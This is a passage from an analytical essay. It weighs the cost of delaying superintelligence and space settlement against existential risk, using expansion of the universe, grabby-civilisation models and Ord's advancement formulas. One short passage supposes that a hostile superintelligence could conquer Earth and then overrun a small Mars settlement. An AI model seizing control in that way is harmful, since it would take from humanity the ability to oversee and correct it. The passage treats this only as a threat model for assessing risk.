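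Politics could cause the longest delay. Binder thinks a lasting ban on an automated economy would be very hard to enforce, because any country that broke it would soon be much richer than the rest. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he also discusses why competition makes it hard for countries to stick to slow growth. This argument is stronger for factories than for probes, since a distant galaxy would not make anyone on Earth richer. But Armstrong and Sandberg argue that some groups would want to spread for other reasons, such as escaping their rulers or stopping rivals from claiming space first. Sandberg also warns that nobody could enforce rules over such distances after the probes had left, so governments would have a reason to settle the rules before the first launch.

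As of November 2025, 46 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 0.3% chance that a Dyson swarm would be under construction five years after AGI (will_aldred 2024). The sample is small, and AGI may fall well short of superintelligence, but the forecast is hard to reconcile with Cotra's estimate of a year or two.

### What a century's delay does to the launch date

Delaying machine intelligence by a century could delay space settlement by a century, by less, or by far more. Suppose superintelligence arrives in either 2056 or 2156 and normally needs 50 years to launch the first probes: 19 to develop the machines and 31 to take Mercury apart.

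| What else happens | First launch if superintelligence arrives in 2056 | First launch if it arrives in 2156 | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes progress towards settlement before superintelligence | 2106 | 2206 | 100 years |
| In the later case, ordinary robots finish the swarm by 2156, and the probes take 10 more years | 2106 | 2166 | 60 years |
| A treaty forbids launches until 2250 in both cases | 2250 | 2250 | None |
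| In the later case, a world government formed during the extra century forbids launches until 3156 | 2106 | 3156 | 1,050 years |

A general slowdown of technology would look most like the first row, and a ban confined to superintelligence might look more like the second. The last two rows depend on politics, which is much harder to predict than how fast factories can multiply. Bostrom assumes that each year of delay in technology delays settlement by a year, which is reasonable only as a central assumption.

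Launching later can also mean arriving earlier. Sandberg showed that it pays to wait d years for a faster probe if

L ÷ v₁ − L ÷ v₂ > d,

where L is the distance in light-years, and v₁ and v₂ are the slower and faster speeds as shares of light speed. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe, a wait of 100 years is worthwhile if it adds more than about a ten-millionth of light speed. A civilisation with superintelligence might therefore hold back its first launches on purpose. Delaying the transition would push back this whole period of improvement, unless people used the extra time to improve the probes themselves.

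### Would settlements protect against extinction?

An earlier transition would have a further advantage if settlements made humanity safer. Elon Musk, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2017), expects "some doomsday event" eventually and wants humanity to live on several planets before then.

Distance does protect against some dangers. An asteroid that hit Earth would not damage a city on Mars. A journey of several months would also act as a quarantine, though not against a disease that took longer to cause symptoms. Supernovas and gamma-ray bursts can affect more than one planetary system, so protection against them requires settlements much farther apart.

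But a refuge only works if it can survive without supplies from Earth. Nautilus' *Mars Is a Second-Rate Backup Plan* judges Mars to be at least as risky as Earth, and so only a partial hedge. A writer on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out that refuges on Earth would protect against some of the same threats at a small fraction of the cost. *Could humanity be saved by sending people to other planets?* considers a self-sustaining city on Mars viable on a scale of centuries. If so, a city begun now would come too late for a transition in 2056, but it could be ready before one in 2326 and protect people from some dangers until then.

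The same piece argues that Mars would help little against a hostile superintelligence, which could take over a small and fragile settlement after conquering Earth. People could escape only if they left so fast that nothing could catch them. Armstrong and Sandberg think such an escape is possible in an expanding universe, but a hostile superintelligence would probably have fast probes before people did.

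War between settlements is harder to judge. A 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 116 billion tonnes of TNT, more than 2,000 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, so any settlement that could launch such probes could devastate its neighbours. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that spreading to other galaxies would reduce the danger of war, especially where the expansion of the universe will soon carry settlements out of each other's reach. Settlements on Mars or around nearby stars would not have this protection.

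## How much of the universe a delay puts out of reach

If delaying superintelligence by 270 years delays the first probes by the same amount, some galaxies that an earlier probe could have reached will move out of range as the universe expands. Astronomers know the expansion well enough to put a number on this loss. Stars will also burn fuel that settlers could have used, but how much this matters depends on how a future civilisation would get its energy. Other civilisations, if any exist, may claim galaxies first, but nobody has observed one, so this loss is hard to estimate.

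### Why there is a limit

Distant galaxies move apart because the space between them expands. Gravity holds smaller structures together, including the Milky Way and the Local Group, whose 55 galaxies will stay close to one another permanently. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, the expansion is speeding up because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy whose density stays the same as space expands. In the long run, the distance between galaxies that gravity does not hold together will double about every 12 billion years.

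This doubling limits how far anything can travel. If distances doubled at the long-run rate from the start, a flash of light leaving Earth today would cover 8.7 billion light-years in the first 12 billion years, measured on a map of where the galaxies are now. Every gap would then be twice as wide, so in the next 12 billion years the light would cover half as much of the map, then a quarter, and so on. The total would approach 17.3 billion light-years but never reach it. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, used the measured amounts of matter and dark energy to calculate the actual limit as 16.5 billion light-years. He calls everything within that distance the "affectable universe", which is also the region a spacecraft could reach at almost the speed of light.

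The observable universe is much larger than the reachable universe, with a radius of 46.4 billion light-years. That radius is the current distance to the farthest sources whose light has reached us, which were much closer when they emitted it. Ord estimates that the observable universe contains about 400 billion galaxies and the reachable universe about 20 billion, so more than 95% of observable galaxies are already out of reach.

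Galaxies 14.4 billion light-years away recede at the speed of light. Light from Earth can still catch up with some galaxies beyond that distance, because the expansion of space carries the light away from Earth too. Even astronomers sometimes mistake that distance for the limit of what can be reached.

### The loss per year

The reachable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies.

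Slower probes reach fewer galaxies, but a given delay puts the same share of them out of reach. A probe that averages half the speed of light travels half as far as light would, so it can reach an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. At a tenth of the speed of light, it can reach only about 20 million. The second column of the table applies to every speed listed because the smaller spheres shrink by the same proportion.

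| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost at nearly light speed | At 50% of light speed | At 10% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 500 million | 30 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | 300 | 40 | 0.3 |
| 270 years | 1 in 20 million | 800 | 100 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | 3,000 | 400 | 3 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 3 million | 400,000 | 3,000 |

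These figures assume that probes stop along the way and speed up again, because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that probes coast all the way, which is partly why they count only 116 million reachable galaxies at half the speed of light. Probes slower than about 0.2% of the speed of light could not easily escape the Milky Way, so the expansion of space would not reduce what they could reach if they started late.

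The popular claim that each year of delay loses humanity about one galaxy matches Ord's figures for probes that average about 70% of the speed of light. The number also depends on what counts as a galaxy. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, count every star cluster heavier than a million Suns, which more than doubles Ord's density of galaxies. They note that a cut-off of 100,000 Suns would multiply their count by seven. At nearly light speed, the loss would be about seven galaxies a year with the first cut-off and about 50 with the second. The popular claim is right to within a factor of a few on the usual definition of a galaxy, but the share lost is a better measure because it does not depend on the definition.

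The share lost also gives a much better sense of how urgent settlement is. In his earlier book *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) wrote that the relative loss is what matters, even though losing whole galaxies every year might seem to call for a "grand strategy of haste". By his calculation, humanity could wait about 50 million years before losing 1% of the reachable universe, and a billion years before losing about 20%. If survival was already nearly certain, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about 50 million years, counting only this loss. Faster probes could also make up for lost time. Because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the probes' speed, raising their average speed by only about one part in 16 billion would cancel out a year's delay.

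The first galaxies to drop out of range are the ones settlers would have reached last. A probe travelling at the speed of light could reach half of all reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% of them within 100 billion. The galaxies lost to a 1,000-year delay are those the probe would have reached about 290 billion years from now or later. Stars like the Sun will have gone out long before then, although Ord expects the smallest red dwarfs to burn for trillions of years. These galaxies are therefore probably worth less than the average galaxy to a civilisation that lives on starlight.

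### Starlight and matter

The stars in the reachable universe together give off about 4 × 10^46 watts, or 1.3 × 10^54 joules a year. The share of usable energy this represents depends on what a civilisation could use. The table combines Ord's estimates of the energy in the reachable universe with the yearly output of its stars.

| What the civilisation can use | Energy available | Share lost per year |
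|---|---|---|
| Starlight only | Less than 9 × 10^64 joules | At least 1 in 70 billion |
| Ordinary matter in and around galaxies, fed into black holes | About 3 × 10^66 joules | 1 in 2.5 trillion |
| The whole mass of all matter, including dark matter | About 3 × 10^69 joules | 1 in 2,000 trillion |

Starlight that nobody collects escapes into space, and settlers who arrive later can't recover it. A star like the Sun has about five billion years left, so a year's delay wastes about one part in five billion of its remaining light. Most stars are smaller and burn much more slowly, so a year's delay wastes a smaller share of their light.

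The delay also grows during the journey. A probe that leaves a year late starts one light-year behind. By the time it approaches a galaxy in the middle of the range, the expansion of space has stretched that gap to about five light-years, so it arrives about five years late. A one-year delay at launch therefore loses more than a year of starlight in distant galaxies, though their stars will also be dimmer by then.

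Stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, so nearly all of their matter will still be there after they go out. Matter that spirals into a black hole gives off about 5.7% of its mass as light before it falls in. If a civilisation could collect this energy, the stars would use up only about one part in nine billion of its supply in 270 years, and the loss from galaxies drifting out of range would be far larger.

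Bostrom's figures for the lives lost per second treat the value of space as a flow, so that whatever goes unused is lost. If the value comes from a stock of matter instead, most of those lives could be lived later, and a delay would make the settled future end later too. Nobody knows whether black-hole power plants are practical, and Ord warns that 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be impossible to collect.

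### Waiting for a colder universe

If matter keeps, a civilisation might do better to leave it unused for a while. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that an advanced civilisation should gather its resources and then sleep until the universe is much colder. Their argument starts from Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information:

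E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is a constant of nature and T is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the waste heat. A computer can avoid most erasures if it works in such a way that every step can be undone. But it must still erase something whenever it corrects an error, and over very long periods errors are unavoidable.

The natural place for a civilisation in space to dump heat is the faint radiation left over from the early universe, now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This radiation cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years the temperature of empty space will level off at roughly 3 × 10^-30 degrees, and a given amount of energy could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as today. Sandberg and colleagues add that a digital civilisation could switch itself off in the meantime, so the wait would seem instantaneous. They offered the idea as one explanation of why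 nobody has seen aliens.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) object in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that erasing information uses up order, and that energy is only one way to supply that order. They measure order by negentropy, the difference between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could become. For example, an engine running between a hot rock and a cold one can power the erasing machine and push the resulting disorder into the cold rock. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky. The universe is full of hot and cold matter that could replace the two rocks, so a civilisation can compute now without giving up any computation later.

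In their analysis, waiting helps only once the civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach to a single temperature. Even after that, using each small drop in the sky's temperature as it came would gain almost nothing, because the number of bit erasures it could perform depends on the square of the drop. It would instead have to wait for the coldest era and use the whole temperature difference at once. Even then, it could first enclose some of the background radiation and use that as a new store.

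Sandberg and colleagues had acknowledged that a store of order could be used to erase information, but they thought that creating one would usually take work. The reply by Bennett and colleagues, that nature already provides such stores, seems decisive for the present era. It is less certain for the very distant future, because their simplified model leaves out how thin the background radiation will become.

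Neither side's argument is a reason to launch late. A civilisation that plans to sleep for a trillion years must still secure its matter before the galaxies drift out of reach, and Bennett and colleagues see the cooling of the sky as another incentive to take control of as much matter as possible. But if most of the future's value lies a trillion years away, a society that reaches its first galaxies 270 years late has missed very little.

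### If dark energy is weakening

All these figures assume that the density of dark energy never changes. The best recent test of this comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies at many distances. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and astronomers can use this distance as a ruler. They measure how large the ruler appears in different eras to work out how fast space was expanding. DESI's second set of measurements, released in 2025, uses more than 14 million galaxies and other distant objects, according to *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026).

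Combined with other observations, the DESI data fit changing dark energy better than constant dark energy. *Beyond j=1* (2026) puts the preference at roughly 3 to 4σ, where σ measures how far a result lies from what chance alone would produce. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) notes that an earlier analysis of the whole pattern of galaxy clustering also favoured changing dark energy when astronomers added data on the background radiation and exploding stars.

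The result depends partly on those exploding stars, whose brightness astronomers use to judge distances. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) reports that the conflict with constant dark energy shrank to 3.2σ after astronomers recalibrated one set of them. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a conflict that large about once in 700 times. Physicists usually require 5σ, or about one in two million, before they claim a discovery. That strictness is justified here because a small error in the stars' brightness could look like a change in dark energy.

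How much a delay puts out of reach depends on w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. Constant dark energy has a w of exactly −1, and weakening dark energy has a w above −1. If w stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps speeding up and only a limited number of galaxies is within reach. But the limit is farther away than it would be with constant dark energy, and each year of delay puts a smaller share of the reachable galaxies out of reach. If w rises above −1/3 and stays there, the expansion slows down and the limit disappears. A late probe could then reach any galaxy that an early one could, given enough time.

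An unlimited range might be worth less than it sounds. Ord points out that most matter may have decayed before probes could reach the most distant regions, and that in a large enough universe other civilisations would eventually surround ours.

Delay would put more of the universe out of reach if w turned out to be below −1. The expansion would then become infinite within a finite time and tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms. If w were −1.1, a standard approximation puts that end about 115 billion years away, so a delay of 270 years would still use up only a tiny part of that time.

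DESI's measurements make it more likely that the share of the reachable universe lost each year is below one part in five billion, but they are not enough to calculate a new figure. They cover only the past, and dark energy that has weakened so far could level off or grow stronger again.

### Other civilisations

Hanson and colleagues developed the best-known model of competition for galaxies. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads in all directions at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it occupies and stops only where it meets another. In the model, grabby civilisations appear at random places, and the chance that one has appeared by a given date rises as a power of the time since the Big Bang (tⁿ).

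The power n comes from a theory of how intelligent life evolves. Lifeless matter may have to pass several "hard steps" to become intelligent life, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all grows as the nth power of the time available. If there are six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long, so most intelligent life should appear in the very distant future around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of it would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

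They explain humanity's early arrival by a deadline. If grabby civilisations soon fill the universe, a young species can find itself under an empty sky only if it appears before they do. The model then needs three numbers:

- They take n from the timing of events in Earth's history, with six as their middle estimate.
- They work out how often grabby civilisations appear by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates when such civilisations start.
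- They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that astronomers have not seen any.

Civilisations that expand quickly arrive soon after the light that reveals them. Ord shows that one spreading at half the speed of light has already come halfway to Earth when it first becomes visible, and faster ones give even less warning. If slow expanders were common, astronomers would probably see huge altered regions in the sky. They have seen none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. They estimate that such civilisations already occupy 40–50% of the universe and that humanity's descendants could meet one in about 200 million to two billion years.

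The loss from a century's delay depends on the time until that meeting. If two civilisations spread at the same speed and one starts 100 years late, the other's head start moves the border between them 50 years' travel closer to the late starter. If the late starter would otherwise have expanded for m years before meeting anyone, it loses about 50 ÷ m of its radius and 150 ÷ m of its volume. The table applies this to two of the model's scenarios.

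| Scenario | Chance of a first meeting by then | Time until the first meeting | Territory lost to a century's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light, n = 6 | 1% | 19 million years | 1 in 130,000 |
| | 25% | 488 million years | 1 in 3.3 million |
| | 75% | 2.2 billion years | 1 in 15 million |
| Three-quarters of the speed of light, n = 12 | 1% | 6 million years | 1 in 40,000 |
| | 25% | 188 million years | 1 in 1.3 million |
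| | 75% | 882 million years | 1 in 6 million |

The last column is, if anything, too high, because it assumes that neighbours on every side are as close as the nearest one. In the 25% and 75% rows, the losses are about three to 40 times as large as the loss from expansion over the same century. But they are shares of a much smaller territory, because each grabby civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At a loss of 1 in 3.3 million, a century's delay loses at most about nine galaxies, compared with 300 if there are no other civilisations. Even in the row with 19 million years, lowering existential risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would more than make up for the delay.

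If humanity delays, it could also lose everything to a grabby civilisation that reaches Earth before the first launch. In the scenario where civilisations expand at half the speed of light, a neighbour that humanity would have met after 19 million years would take 38 million years to arrive if humanity stayed at home. If the chance of an arrival within that time is 1%, spread evenly, the risk is about 1 in 40 million per century.

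On the impersonal view, nothing is lost when aliens settle galaxies that humanity would otherwise have settled, provided the aliens live as well as humanity's descendants would have. Whether humanity should race them therefore depends on how good their lives are likely to be, and there is no evidence about that.

The model's weakest point is its starting premise that humanity is surprisingly early. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), by S. Jay Olson, presents a similar model without the hard-steps formula. In that model, if no civilisation expands, humanity arrives only slightly before the average date, which leaves little to explain. Planets around small stars may also be poor places for life, because many suffer violent flares or keep one side permanently facing their star. Hanson and colleagues answer that life could take paths very different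 from Earth's, for example on planets covered by oceans. But they also find that with six hard steps and no planet habitable for more than ten billion years, as much as 10.6% of advanced life could appear before humanity. Being that early would be a coincidence of about one in ten, which is weak evidence for an alien deadline.

The assumption that expanding civilisations are easy to see is also doubtful. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts part of the model but argues that expansion could be quiet. Ord describes how a civilisation could stay hidden by delaying visible projects in each galaxy until their light could no longer expose it. We could then infer nothing from an empty sky about how fast aliens spread. In the model, though, meeting times depend mainly on n and on how early humanity is, so slower expansion would reduce the number of galaxies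 at stake much more than the share lost to a century's delay.

Finally, the estimate of how common grabby civilisations are rests on a single date, humanity's own. Hanson and colleagues defend this by comparing it to standing on a strange planet and judging its gravity from how high you could jump, even if you never do. But a person who guesses the height of a jump has jumped many times before, and nobody has ever watched a civilisation set out for other galaxies. If there are no rivals within reach, the share of the universe that a century's delay puts out of reach falls back to about one part in 50 million.

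## What it is worth to move the whole future earlier

An earlier transition would bring forward more than the settlement of space. Cures for diseases, new political institutions and new weapons might all arrive sooner, and so might whatever eventually ends human history. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord offers a way to calculate the value of moving everything forward at once.

### The future as an area

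A curve on a graph can show how much value humanity produces at each moment, with time along the bottom and value as the height. A classical utilitarian would measure the height by adding up the happiness at that moment and subtracting the suffering. Others might also count knowledge, equality or works of art. The total value of the future is the area under the curve from today until humanity ends. If the average height is v̄ and humanity lasts another τ years, the total is v̄ × τ.

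The method works only if value can be assigned to particular times and added up. It cannot represent the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who will ever live, because nobody can calculate that average one year at a time. It also leaves out rights and unbreakable moral rules. Ord gives a year's value the same weight whenever it comes. In the online discussion of a summary also titled *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he explained that "humanity" includes any worthy successors to *Homo sapiens*, so the curve could continue even if digital people replaced biological ones.

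An advancement moves the rest of the curve to the left by a fixed time, δt. If v(t) is the original height at time t, the new height is v(t + δt). After a one-year advancement, people reach every later stage of history a year sooner. A delay moves the curve to the right.

A speed-up squeezes the curve instead, so that the new height is v(γ × t), with γ greater than 1. If γ is 1.01, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so their lead keeps growing.

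People who talk about speeding up AI usually have an advancement in mind. Superintelligence might make history run much faster, but if it is coming anyway, getting it in 2056 instead of 2326 only makes the fast period start earlier. After the transition, the two histories stay 270 years apart. Ord makes the same point about farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only brought forward a change that was already coming.

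Lasting speed-ups may not be possible. In the discussion of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, one commenter argued that value will eventually level off or reach some physical limit on its growth, so an apparent speed-up is actually an advancement. Suppose humanity would take 10,000 years to reach its highest level and then stay there. Progressing 1% faster would get it there about 100 years sooner, and after that the lead would stop growing.

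### Fixed and moving ends

To find the value of an advancement, divide the original curve into these pieces:

- A is the next δt years.
- B is everything from then until humanity's original end.
- C is the δt years that would have followed if humanity had not ended then.

Without the advancement, the future is worth A + B. The advancement skips A. (A real advancement would take some time to get ahead, but Ord thinks this makes little difference.) What people get in exchange depends on whether the end also comes earlier.

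If humanity ends on a fixed date, people live through B and then C, so the advancement is worth C − A. Let v₀ be the value of a year now and v_τ the value of a year at the end. If neither changes much over δt years, then

value of the advancement ≈ (v_τ − v₀) × δt.

If progress also brings the end forward by δt, people get only B, so the advancement is worth −A, or about −v₀ × δt. For example, if a year now is worth 1 and a year at the end is worth 1,000, a one-year advancement gains 999 if the end date stays fixed and loses 1 if the end also comes a year earlier.

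In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares the second case to an album whose songs keep getting better. A listener who skips a good early track reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. Similarly, the advancement makes life better at most future dates than it would otherwise have been then, but all of those better years would have happened anyway, and one good year is lost.

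The approximations are accurate to within 5% for a one-year advancement if value changes by less than 5% a year. For a 270-year advancement they could be far off, but C − A and −A remain exact. A then stands for the 270 extra years that people in the slow history live without superintelligence, and those years might be much better or worse than the present.

Ord's examples of fixed ends are the Sun burning out, an asteroid and a supervolcano. His examples of moving ends include nuclear war, using up resources too soon, and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. The clearest case of a moving end is an invention that always destroys the civilisation that makes it. The end could also be a permanent tyranny worse than life today, in which case the question is whether progress makes the tyranny begin sooner.

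An advancement can be good in expectation even though nobody knows which kind of end is coming. If q is the probability of a fixed end, a year's advancement gains an expected q × v_τ and loses v₀, so it is worthwhile if q is greater than v₀ ÷ v_τ. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, any chance of a fixed end above 10% is enough, and Ord calls this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. The threshold is far lower for someone who values a year by the number of people alive in it. Counting only biological humans, Bostrom estimates that 10^23 people could be alive at once, about ten trillion times as many as today, so a one-in-a-trillion chance that such a future has a fixed end would be enough.

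The blog post *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* similarly defends haste by arguing that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably confined to a small region and badly governed, so most of the value lies in futures with a fixed end. It also considers the counterargument that slowing down would be better if moving ends were 15 times as likely and fixed-end futures only ten times as valuable. But by Ord's formula, the total value of each future is irrelevant. With those odds, an advancement is good if a year at the fixed end is worth more than 16 present years.

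If moving the future earlier also moves its end earlier, the advancement is bad only if present years are good, because it in effect skips some of them. If the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in human lives, skipping a year is a gain.

### Why a longer future does not make haste more valuable

Neither formula for an advancement contains τ, the length of the future. If the end date is fixed, moving history a year earlier replaces one present year with one final year, whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. A longer future makes this exchange more valuable only if the extra time lets humanity achieve more before the end.

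Reducing existential risk, by contrast, is worth more the longer the future lasts. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the dangers of the near future, and some policy raises this to 81%. The expected value of everything afterwards rises by 1/80, or 1.25%. If the future is a thousand times as long, that 1.25% is worth a thousand times as much. A lasting improvement in the values that guide humanity would scale in the same way.

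| Change | Value with a fixed end | Value with a moving end |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement by δt years | (v_τ − v₀) × δt | −v₀ × δt |
| Speed-up by a factor γ | (v_τ − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ |
| Multiplying the chance of survival by s | (s − 1) × v̄ × τ | (s − 1) × v̄ × τ |

Ord considers a future lasting a million years, a typical lifespan for a species. If humanity spends most of that time at a high and steady level, moving all progress forward by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. He guesses that gaining the year could take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

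AI might be an exception, because a small industry could move much of the rest of the economy forward. In the discussion of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord agreed that advancing AI plausibly advances roughly everything. But he still thought that lowering existential risk by 0.0001% would be easier than bringing AI forward by a year, especially without adding more risk than the extra year is worth. That seems right for one person choosing a career. A government ban on superintelligence, however, would change the date by decades and the risk by whole percentage points, so a government considering one would need to weigh the two changes against each other.

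### What a year is worth in a billion-year future

How much a year's advancement adds to the future's total value depends on how value changes over time. Suppose humanity's future has a fixed end in a billion years. If value quickly rises to a plateau and stays there, advancement adds one more year at the plateau, which is about one part in a billion of the total.

Now suppose that people settle space in all directions at a steady speed. The settled region is a sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of its radius. If each settled place goes on producing value at a constant rate, the value of a year at time t is c × t³, where c is a constant. The total value is then

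c × τ⁴ ÷ 4,

and the final year is worth c × τ³. Dividing the second by the first gives 4 ÷ τ, or four parts in a billion. A year's advancement is worth four times as great a share as on the plateau because the final year is four times as good as the average one.

Ord also considers places with a fixed stock of resources that settlers use up. The value gained each year then depends on how many new places settlers reach that year, so it grows with the sphere's surface area, which is proportional to the square of the radius.

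| How value grows until the fixed end | One year earlier adds | 270 years earlier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Flat plateau | 1 part in a billion | 1 part in 3.7 million |
| With the square of time | 3 parts in a billion | 1 part in 1.2 million |
| With the cube of time | 4 parts in a billion | 1 part in 930,000 |
| By 1% a year throughout | 1% | About 14 times the original total |

With cubic growth, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 2.5 million years, rather than Bostrom's 10 million. The differences among the first three rows are tiny compared with the uncertainty about how long humanity will last.

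Speeding up progress can compete with improving safety only if value grows exponentially, because an advancement then improves every future year by the same percentage. Such growth cannot last anywhere near a billion years. At 1% a year, value would increase by a factor of 10^80 in less than 19,000 years. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to be worth as much as the whole world is today. Most of those atoms would also be out of reach, since even a probe travelling at the speed of light would still be inside the Milky Way by then.

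Cubic growth is a reasonable assumption for the first billion years, but much later it too would stop, as settlers neared the edge of the reachable universe.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that general progress hardly matters in the long run because it will eventually plateau. He accepts that technology greatly improves people's lives over the next few generations, but he expects material progress to run its course long before humanity ends. Distant descendants would then live in a "saturated" world, where their quality of life no longer depends on what happened this century. If the world of 1800 had magically become the world of 1900, the next hundred years would have been much more pleasant, but later events would have been the same, only a century earlier. He therefore cares much more about which kinds of progress come first, especially whether people learn to solve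 problems faster than they create them.

Christiano's argument shows that an advancement would not make life on the plateau better, but one could still make the plateau longer. If the end date is fixed, people who reach the plateau a century early spend an extra century there, which is worth a great deal if they live on billions of worlds. The plateau is a strong reason to put safety ahead of haste, but it is not a reason to think that haste is bad. That conclusion requires the end to come sooner when the plateau does.

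### Does an earlier transition move the end?

Suppose the transition to superintelligence has the same 20% chance of ending in existential catastrophe whether it happens in 2056 or 2326. If it goes badly, human history ends then, so the 2056 transition loses 270 years of ordinary human life. If it goes well, humanity might last until some fixed date far in the future, in which case the 2056 transition gains 270 years of a much better life.

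If r is the probability of catastrophe, the fast history has the higher expected value when

(1 − r) × v_good > v₀,

where v_good is the value of a year late in the good future and v₀ is the average value of a year without superintelligence. With a 20% risk, the good years need to be only 1.25 times as good as the ordinary ones. Even with a 90% risk, ten times is enough. A settled galaxy would easily pass this test if lives add up.

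So if waiting changed only the date, the impersonal view would favour the fast history, even at a high risk. But the advantage would be extremely small. If the plateau lasted a billion years, a change of a hundredth of a percentage point in existential risk would matter several hundred times as much, whether it came from safety work during the wait or from avoiding dangers by moving faster.

Even a successful transition does not guarantee a fixed end. A civilisation that lives on stored matter can finish later if it starts later. If it lives on starlight instead, its timing depends on the stars. Its final years may be poor as the stars go out, but an early start still helps until the best period is over. Ord treats this early start as a temporary advancement, worth the difference between the value of a year at the peak and a year now. He says Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste concerns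 this kind of advancement.

An earlier transition may also change the curve in ways other than shifting it sideways. A well-controlled superintelligence might prevent wars and pandemics that would otherwise have ended humanity, but an early one might be badly controlled and end humanity when a later attempt would have succeeded.

The rest of history also might not move earlier along with AI. In Ord's pure advancement, safety research, laws and moral understanding all arrive earlier by the same amount as technology, but a race between AI companies may speed up technology more than the rest. Ord points out that if advancing everything were bad but advancing some parts were good, advancing only the remaining parts would be even worse. He thinks this could justify delaying technological and economic progress while promoting better institutions.

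A 270-year ban on superintelligence would also not be a delay in Ord's sense, because everything else could keep developing during the ban. His formulas fit a general slowdown of technology much better.

### Skipped dangers, longer futures and impatience

One reply to Ord's moving-end result is that an advancement that skips a year might also skip some danger. Suppose, for illustration, that living with nuclear weapons carries a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year. If a burst of progress shortens that period by a year, humanity's chance of survival rises by about 0.1%. On a billion-year plateau, that is worth a million times as much as the extra year. Ord accepts that skipped risk could make an advancement good even if all the later risk also arrives earlier. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rely partly on this effect in an economic model where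 faster progress cuts the time spent at each level of technology.

Whether an advancement skips danger depends on how the danger arises. An accidental missile launch can happen in any year, so fewer years mean fewer chances of one. But if the danger comes from a single experiment that somebody will run sooner or later, running it early avoids nothing. Ord describes the difference with two curves, one showing the chance that humanity is still alive at each date and the other showing the yearly risk to those who have survived so far. If an advancement moves the survival curve to the left, humanity faces all the same danger sooner, but if it moves the risk curve, humanity escapes the danger of the skipped year.

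Progress might also lengthen the future by bringing forward protection against natural disasters. Ord finds this idea intriguing but doubts that it can do much, because the natural risk is already so small. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, and he takes the fossil record to show that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 1,000 per century. Progress seems to be creating larger risks. He adds that this argument would be a new case for progress, based on a longer future instead of a better one.

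Although natural risk is small compared with the dangers people create, it is not small compared with the value of an advancement. A risk of one in 1,000 per century is about one in 100,000 per year. If advancing progress by a year brought complete protection a year sooner, the gain in survival could be worth up to 10,000 times as much as the extra year on a billion-year plateau. Even at a hundredth of that risk, protection would matter more than the extra year. The reply therefore works if progress adds no new dangers, which Ord doubts.

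Others argue that society needs steady growth to remain stable. Ord finds this plausible, but notes that it supports faster growth only when growth is too slow. If 3–5% a year is the safest range, raising growth from 2% would help, but raising it above 5% might do harm. He also stresses that he is comparing earlier progress with later progress, not disputing the claim that progress is better than permanent stagnation. A reason to postpone superintelligence is therefore not necessarily a reason to never build it.

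The last argument for speed is to give less weight to later years. Suppose each year's value counts for 1% less than the previous year's. If an advancement moves the whole future, including its end, one year earlier, everything that remains counts for about 1% more. This makes up for the lost year if the discounted value of the rest of the future is more than 100 times the value of the present year, as it would be in a long future where life keeps improving.

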